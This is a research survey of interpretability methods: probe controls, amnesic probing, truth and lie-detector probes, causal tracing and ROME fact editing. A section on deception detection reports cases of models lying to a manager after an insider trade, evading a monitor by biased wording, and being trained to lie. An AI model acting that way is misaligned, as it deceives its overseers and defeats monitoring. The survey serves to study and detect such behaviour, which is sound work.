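Code length again reversed Hewitt and Liang's ranking of the layers. Encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits with the first LSTM layer and 115 with the second, so the tags were easier to extract from the first. Encoding the random labels took 515 and 717. The second layer's higher selectivity therefore seems to arise because words are harder to memorize from it, rather than because it represents parts of speech more clearly. Code length is also more stable for comparing these layers than the multilayer probe's accuracy, which was higher for one layer or the other depending on the random seed.

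Random encoders still do fairly well on this measure. In a separate experiment, encoding the tags took 192 kilobits using the first layer of a trained ELMo, 294 using the first layer of one with random weights above its embeddings, and 462 using the embeddings alone. Even random mixing of context therefore made the tags easier to predict. The difference between the trained and random models was much less visible in their accuracy, which was 97.8% and 95.7%.

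### Properties the task did not need

A property that is easy to extract from a model may play no part in its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on data in which the property could not help. The main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made two similar datasets, one in which both subjects were singular and another in which both objects were, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

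Probes could read tense from one type of BiLSTM with 82.8% accuracy when tense was useless and 82.9% when it was useful, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four types of model and all three properties, the two accuracies never differed by more than 2.7 points. Memorized words can't explain the result, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training data did not recur in its test data.

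Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. With random starting embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% for the same type of BiLSTM, but accuracy was again nearly the same whether or not the task needed tense.

Ravichander and colleagues then used artificial strings to remove any connection with natural language. The model had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but kept less information about the *c*.

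A single clear case is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't always detect a property the model needs. These experiments used small models that are now old, so they don't show how often probes detect properties that large language models don't need.

### Removing a property from BERT

To find out whether a particular model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from the activations and measured the effect on the output. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it relied on. If h is the list of activations and w is a direction of length one, the edited activations are

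h′ = h − (w · h)w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4), so a linear probe can no longer use the first coordinate. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal. The accuracy is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

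| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic parts of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
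| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases with over 80% accuracy, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Probes were least accurate on dependency labels, but removing those had the largest effect on word prediction. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero, though six is too few for a reliable estimate. The phrase boundary result is stronger evidence because it is a direct counterexample to the claim that a model uses any information a probe can detect.

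That counterexample applies only to the final layer and to words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing them from some of the middle layers also lowered it. BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the final layer.

The large effect for dependency labels is less certain. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30 and removes most information of any kind. With masked words, deleting either the dependency directions or random ones reduced accuracy to 4.7%. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels when words are masked.

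Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. The original method failed its own control for two of them, dependency labels and detailed parts of speech, because random deletions did more damage than targeted ones, even when the words were visible.

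They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, running from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Both needed to delete only 41 directions for dependency labels. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while deleting 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

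BERT therefore seems to use dependency labels, or something closely correlated with them, but the effect is roughly 7 to 15 points instead of the original 87. The two newer methods also passed the random-direction control for both sets of part-of-speech tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

### Control tasks in recent papers

No one seems to have published a count of how many probing papers use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a standard baseline for probes, but list missing baselines among the field's problems. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did count papers that overlooked a related correction. They found that 59 papers had cited *Amnesic Probing* since 2024 without mentioning either of the more precise removal methods, though some of those papers may not have run a removal experiment.

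Some recent papers use the control task almost unchanged. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, as Hewitt and Liang did. Others adapt it because memorizing words is not always the most likely shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that process sequences step by step, for instance to track whether a count is odd or even. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored 50% and real probes at least 99.97%, so the probe's capacity to memorize can't explain the result.

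*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a model's hidden states as it writes out its reasoning, to predict which states will help when patched into another run. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control. Probes for truth and deception need similarly specific controls because they could also rely on a statement's topic or wording.

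## Probes for truth and deception

Language models sometimes output statements that they would label as false in another context. A probe that detected this from a model's activations would work as a lie detector, so researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The main risk is that a probe detects something that only correlates with truth in its training statements, such as whether a statement is widely believed, and control tasks do little to address this.

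### Finding truth without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, called a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". One of the two must be true, but the most obvious difference between their activations comes from the last word. CCS tries to remove this difference by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and likewise for the "No" texts.

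A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes". Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate. The accuracy of CCS therefore can't fall below 50%.

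Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. They saw this as a first sign that CCS can recover a model's knowledge when its output is false. This evidence is weak because they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual. They did not test CCS on deliberate lies.

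Burns and colleagues justified the method by arguing that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way. For comparison, they also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy without using consistency, which casts some doubt on their argument.

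### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and suppose the probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe that is less than certain can be changed to produce any other classification without changing its loss.

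The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took a set of prompts containing film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Without the extra words, CCS, PCA and a clustering method called k-means all classified the reviews well. With the words added, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. Some of the CCS probes did this with 100% accuracy.

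In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion, which was positive or negative at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matches the one Alice used, rather than represent her opinion.

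Another test used a prompt that said Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate in this test, so they don't fail in every case where CCS does.

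Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations. The results overturn the claim that consistency singles out what a model knows, but not the narrower claim that CCS and PCA can find truth when it is the most prominent difference within the contrast pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to make truth more prominent by normalizing activations within clusters. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, this should remove much of the difference between them. The method would not help separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to remain a problem for unsupervised methods.

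### Statements with "not"

Probes trained with labels have a different weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a set of truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year. The probes learned from statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on a topic left out of training. They then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent for three layers of LLaMA 30B:

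| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half the negated statements were true, so the probes in the third column did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have been right about 18% of the time, so these probes seem to have been partly sensitive to it. The last column is more troubling because those probes were barely better than chance even after training on the original version of every fact and on 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in simple affirmative sentences.

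CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on simple statements paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for those with it, so it had detected the negation that normalization was supposed to hide. This probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, which let it use differences that remain after normalization subtracts the averages. This might have been harder with a linear probe, but accuracy stayed low in all the variants they tried.

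They also argued that stricter consistency rules would not solve the problem. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

Consistency can't identify truth, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as a probe for truth. Consistency is still a reasonable requirement, though. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) places affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checks whether the probe's output changes coherently, on the grounds that an incoherent probe has not found a belief.

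### Truth directions that handle negation

In response to these failures, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced sets of simple, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set and tested them on others, using three sizes of LLaMA-2. Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on the other sets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words.

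A probe might appear to detect truth when it actually detects how likely a sentence is, because true sentences are often more probable. Negation can test this. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although the resulting sentence is false. For negated translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark trained control probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. The control probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative, so the truth probes must have detected more than probability.

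They then changed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the effect on whether the model called a translation true or false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones, or the reverse. The most effective directions came from a simple probe that subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. Trained on statements about cities and their negations, this probe scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52.

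The directions from the likely-text control also scored 0.70 and 0.54, which makes these results harder to interpret. On the affirmative translations used in this test, truth and probability correlated at 0.95, so changing either could have had much the same effect. The tests on new kinds of statement are better evidence for a truth direction than the interventions are. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their simple statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

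Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered a geometric explanation of the negation failures in *Truth is Universal*. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G, separates them whether or not the statement contains a negation. The other, t_P, points one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. In simplified form,

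activation = τ t_G + τs t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Take t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2):

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

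A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2) and misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds cancels t_P out of the averages and leaves the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly. This explains how a probe can do worse than chance on negations, and why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when the training data included opposite statements. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in several models from the LLaMA and Gemma families.

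*Truth is Universal* also introduced a classifier based on these directions, which was 94% accurate on simple statements. A harder test used 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produced the lie. The classifier, trained only on simple statements, detected these lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted that t_G might still be a combination of other features and that confidence in it would require many more tests on new kinds of data.

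There is some reason to expect models to learn a linear truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, which makes it plausible that truth directions are more than an accident of the probing datasets. However, the network in this setting learned the distinction because it helped predict the text that followed, so context may affect what the direction represents.

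### Why deception is hard to label

A truth probe can miss some kinds of deception. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes on activations to distinguish honest behaviour from deceptive behaviour more broadly. In one of their tests, a model role-plays a trading bot and receives a stock tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

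In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can be sure what a high score on such a test means. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues say that a model holds a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. They identify three obstacles to applying that standard.

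An answer that looks deceptive may be a trained habit. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, a researcher has to change the information the model has about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

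Role-play causes a second ambiguity, since a model playing Alpha may treat the whole scenario as fiction and not intend to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, looked like prompts they would meet in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have led the models to notice that the scenarios were artificial.

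The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, whereas with MASK prompts, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. In the first case, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might be mislabelling an honest answer.

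One alternative is to label an answer as deceptive only when the model states a plan to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These labels are fairly clear for current models, but a detector validated on them may work only when the model puts its deception into words. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples needed to find out whether existing probes detect strategic deception, so the claim that they do is untested.

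### Personas, compliance and trained lies

Some 2026 studies test for particular shortcuts instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who regards role-play as honest could reject this definition, but it makes labelling straightforward, and users see the same false content whether or not it counts as a lie.

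If every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary one, a probe can tell them apart just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to separate true answers from false ones.

To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth goes against a cue that usually accompanies it:

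- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer becomes more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

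All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The failures narrow the earlier claims of robust lie detection, even for probes that had done well on new topics or types of statement. Bürger is also an author of this study, so the criticism does not come only from sceptics of the approach. The study presents a new linear probe that passes all three tests. This probe's training data include answers that conflict with instructions, so passing the compliance test is weaker evidence that it will resist unforeseen cues.

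Studies of these probes increasingly test them on unfamiliar kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains separate probes for four language models on transcripts in which the model was instructed to deceive, then scores them on up to three other settings. It labels a reply in the training data as a lie if the model gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it also counts replies in which the model is only following an instruction to give a false answer.

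*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested whether lie detectors still work when models lie because of their training rather than their prompt. This required models that believe the opposite of what they say, and Cooney found that most existing models trained to lie had not been shown to hold such beliefs. Cooney trained 13 new models and checked their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought and on tasks outside their training. The study compared two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that judged the chain of thought.

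When prompts caused the lying, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the models trained to lie, the two probes and the output-probability classifier did much worse. The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought. This selection does not explain why the probes did so much worse than on prompted lies. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

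## Causal tracing and where model editing works

Probes can show which activations contain information about a fact, but not which ones the model needs in order to recall it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find the necessary ones by patching activations while a language model completed sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They called this method causal tracing and used its results to choose which layer to change when rewriting a fact. Later checks contradicted the assumption that tracing shows which layer to edit, but left much of the tracing result intact.

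### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back a saved activation at a chosen token and layer.

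If P is the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The noise has a total effect of 0.8, and the restored activation has an indirect effect of 0.4, so restoring that one activation recovers half of the probability the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, could complete correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject raised it by up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its output there.

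At the subject's last token, the MLPs (also called feed-forward layers) mattered much more than attention. Restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, since restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer raised the probability. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve facts by taking in a representation of the subject and adding properties the model has memorized about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence.

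The pattern is an average with exceptions. For a question about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. An MLP contains two weight matrices. ROME treats the second, W, as a memory that receives a key k representing the subject and returns a value Wk representing what the model knows about it. To store a new value v under that key, it replaces W with

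Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps preserve other memories. ROME uses gradient descent to find v, an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is.

In a small example of the formula, the two coordinates of a value stand for "Seattle" and "Paris", C is the identity matrix, and W multiplies every key by 4. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), so its value is (4, 0). The Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 4). Setting v = (0, 4) moves the Space Needle to Paris and gives Λ = (−4, 4). The edited matrix returns (0, 4) for the Space Needle and still returns (0, 4) for the Eiffel Tower. But another subject with the overlapping key (0.8, 0.6) goes from (3.2, 2.4) to (0, 5.6), so the edit moves that subject to Paris too.

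Because of such side effects, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for models to adopt, with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. It still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of questions about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing.

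Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalized best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak that causal tracing had found. They took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. However, they had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

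### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing results agreed on average, but both averages could peak in the middle layers even if tracing gave no information about where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

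Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75. They measured the tracing effect as the share of lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13), whereas they should work better if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict rewrite scores across nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

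ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, tracing still added little for paraphrase scores, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, and the tracing effect alone explained 0.1%.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localization method that sets activations to zero. For the 74 facts that tracing placed in only a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%, so the spread of facts over many layers doesn't explain the result.

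Hase and colleagues then looked for a kind of editing that tracing might predict better. They tested five tasks, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and two versions of constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer or five layers while limiting how far each weight can move. The table shows how many percentage points of variance the tracing effect added to what the choice of layer already explained:

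| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave in the corrupted run | 0 to 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0 to 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0 to 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 0.3 to 3.2 |

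The small result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help an editor remove it. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, and only when the editing method was fine-tuning (2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five). Fact forcing is the task most like causal tracing, because both try to recover the true answer from a noisy subject. Even for fact forcing with fine-tuning, the choice of layer alone explained 63% to 70% of the variance, so an editor would still do better to ignore tracing and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

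### Overwriting a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit can override information that the model stores in a different layer. Take a simplified model in which three MLPs each add a pair of scores, for "Seattle" and "Paris", to the residual stream. The model turns the sums into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. Only layer 2 knows where the Space Needle is:

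| Run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum | P(Seattle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.98 |
| Corrupted | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Layer 2 restored | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.98 |
| Layer 3 restored | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Clean, layer 3 edited | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 6) | (4, 6) | 0.12 |

Tracing correctly locates the fact in layer 2, where the indirect effect is 0.48, and detects nothing in layer 3. Yet editing layer 3 to add 6 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, giving "Paris" a probability of 0.88. Replacing layer 2's output could achieve the same probability with a score of only 2 for "Paris". This advantage doesn't matter for ROME, because it searches for whatever value produces the new answer.

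In a real transformer, later layers respond to what earlier ones add, so an edit can't always work this way. Hase and colleagues note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which makes ROME's success at so many layers harder to explain. They left their hypothesis for others to test.

The fact-by-fact comparison overturns the claim that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, at least for short factual statements in the models Hase and colleagues tested. It does not refute the claim that tracing finds where information about the subject passes through the model. They accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. In the simplified model too, the tracing result is correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that editing layer 3 will fail.

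### Noise or a different name

How sharply tracing locates a fact depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing one subject with another of the same length in tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Restoring MLPs at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but a barely visible one when they replaced the subject. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

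Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with several kinds of noise, but noisy embeddings of any kind never occur in training. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads identify the right name, and on clean prompts their attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to that name in the same way. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

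Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. The choice of corruption may also change which information an experimenter traces. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" hides everything about the subject, while replacing it with "The Colosseum" preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark.

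The measure of success matters too. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", partly because a probability can't fall below zero and may therefore hide components that work against the right answer. They compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens:

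| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The evidence that the last token is especially important is therefore weaker than the original plots suggested.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the highest effect for groups of three, five and ten layers was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A group of layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, so a peak plotted at layer 17 is evidence about the whole group around it.

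Rewording a prompt can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for tracing and editing, reports results for three prompts that mention the Eiffel Tower and have Paris as the answer. Tracing placed the fact at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but if tracing found the one layer where a model stores a fact, rewording the prompt should not change the result this much.

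The broader region has held up better. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which fill in a row of masked tokens over several steps. In all four, noise-based tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Park and Jo also found this region with a gradient-based attribution and by disabling MLPs, so it is unlikely to be just a product of the noise. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out.

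### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers often test a claimed location by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much evidence this test provides. They studied an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation for false answers towards its average for true ones.

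The same procedure worked much better at the chosen heads than at 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which initially suggested that location mattered a great deal. But the vectors come from the same activations that the probes use to select the heads, so heads where probes do badly may get poor vectors. An edit at those heads could fail even if a better edit would succeed.

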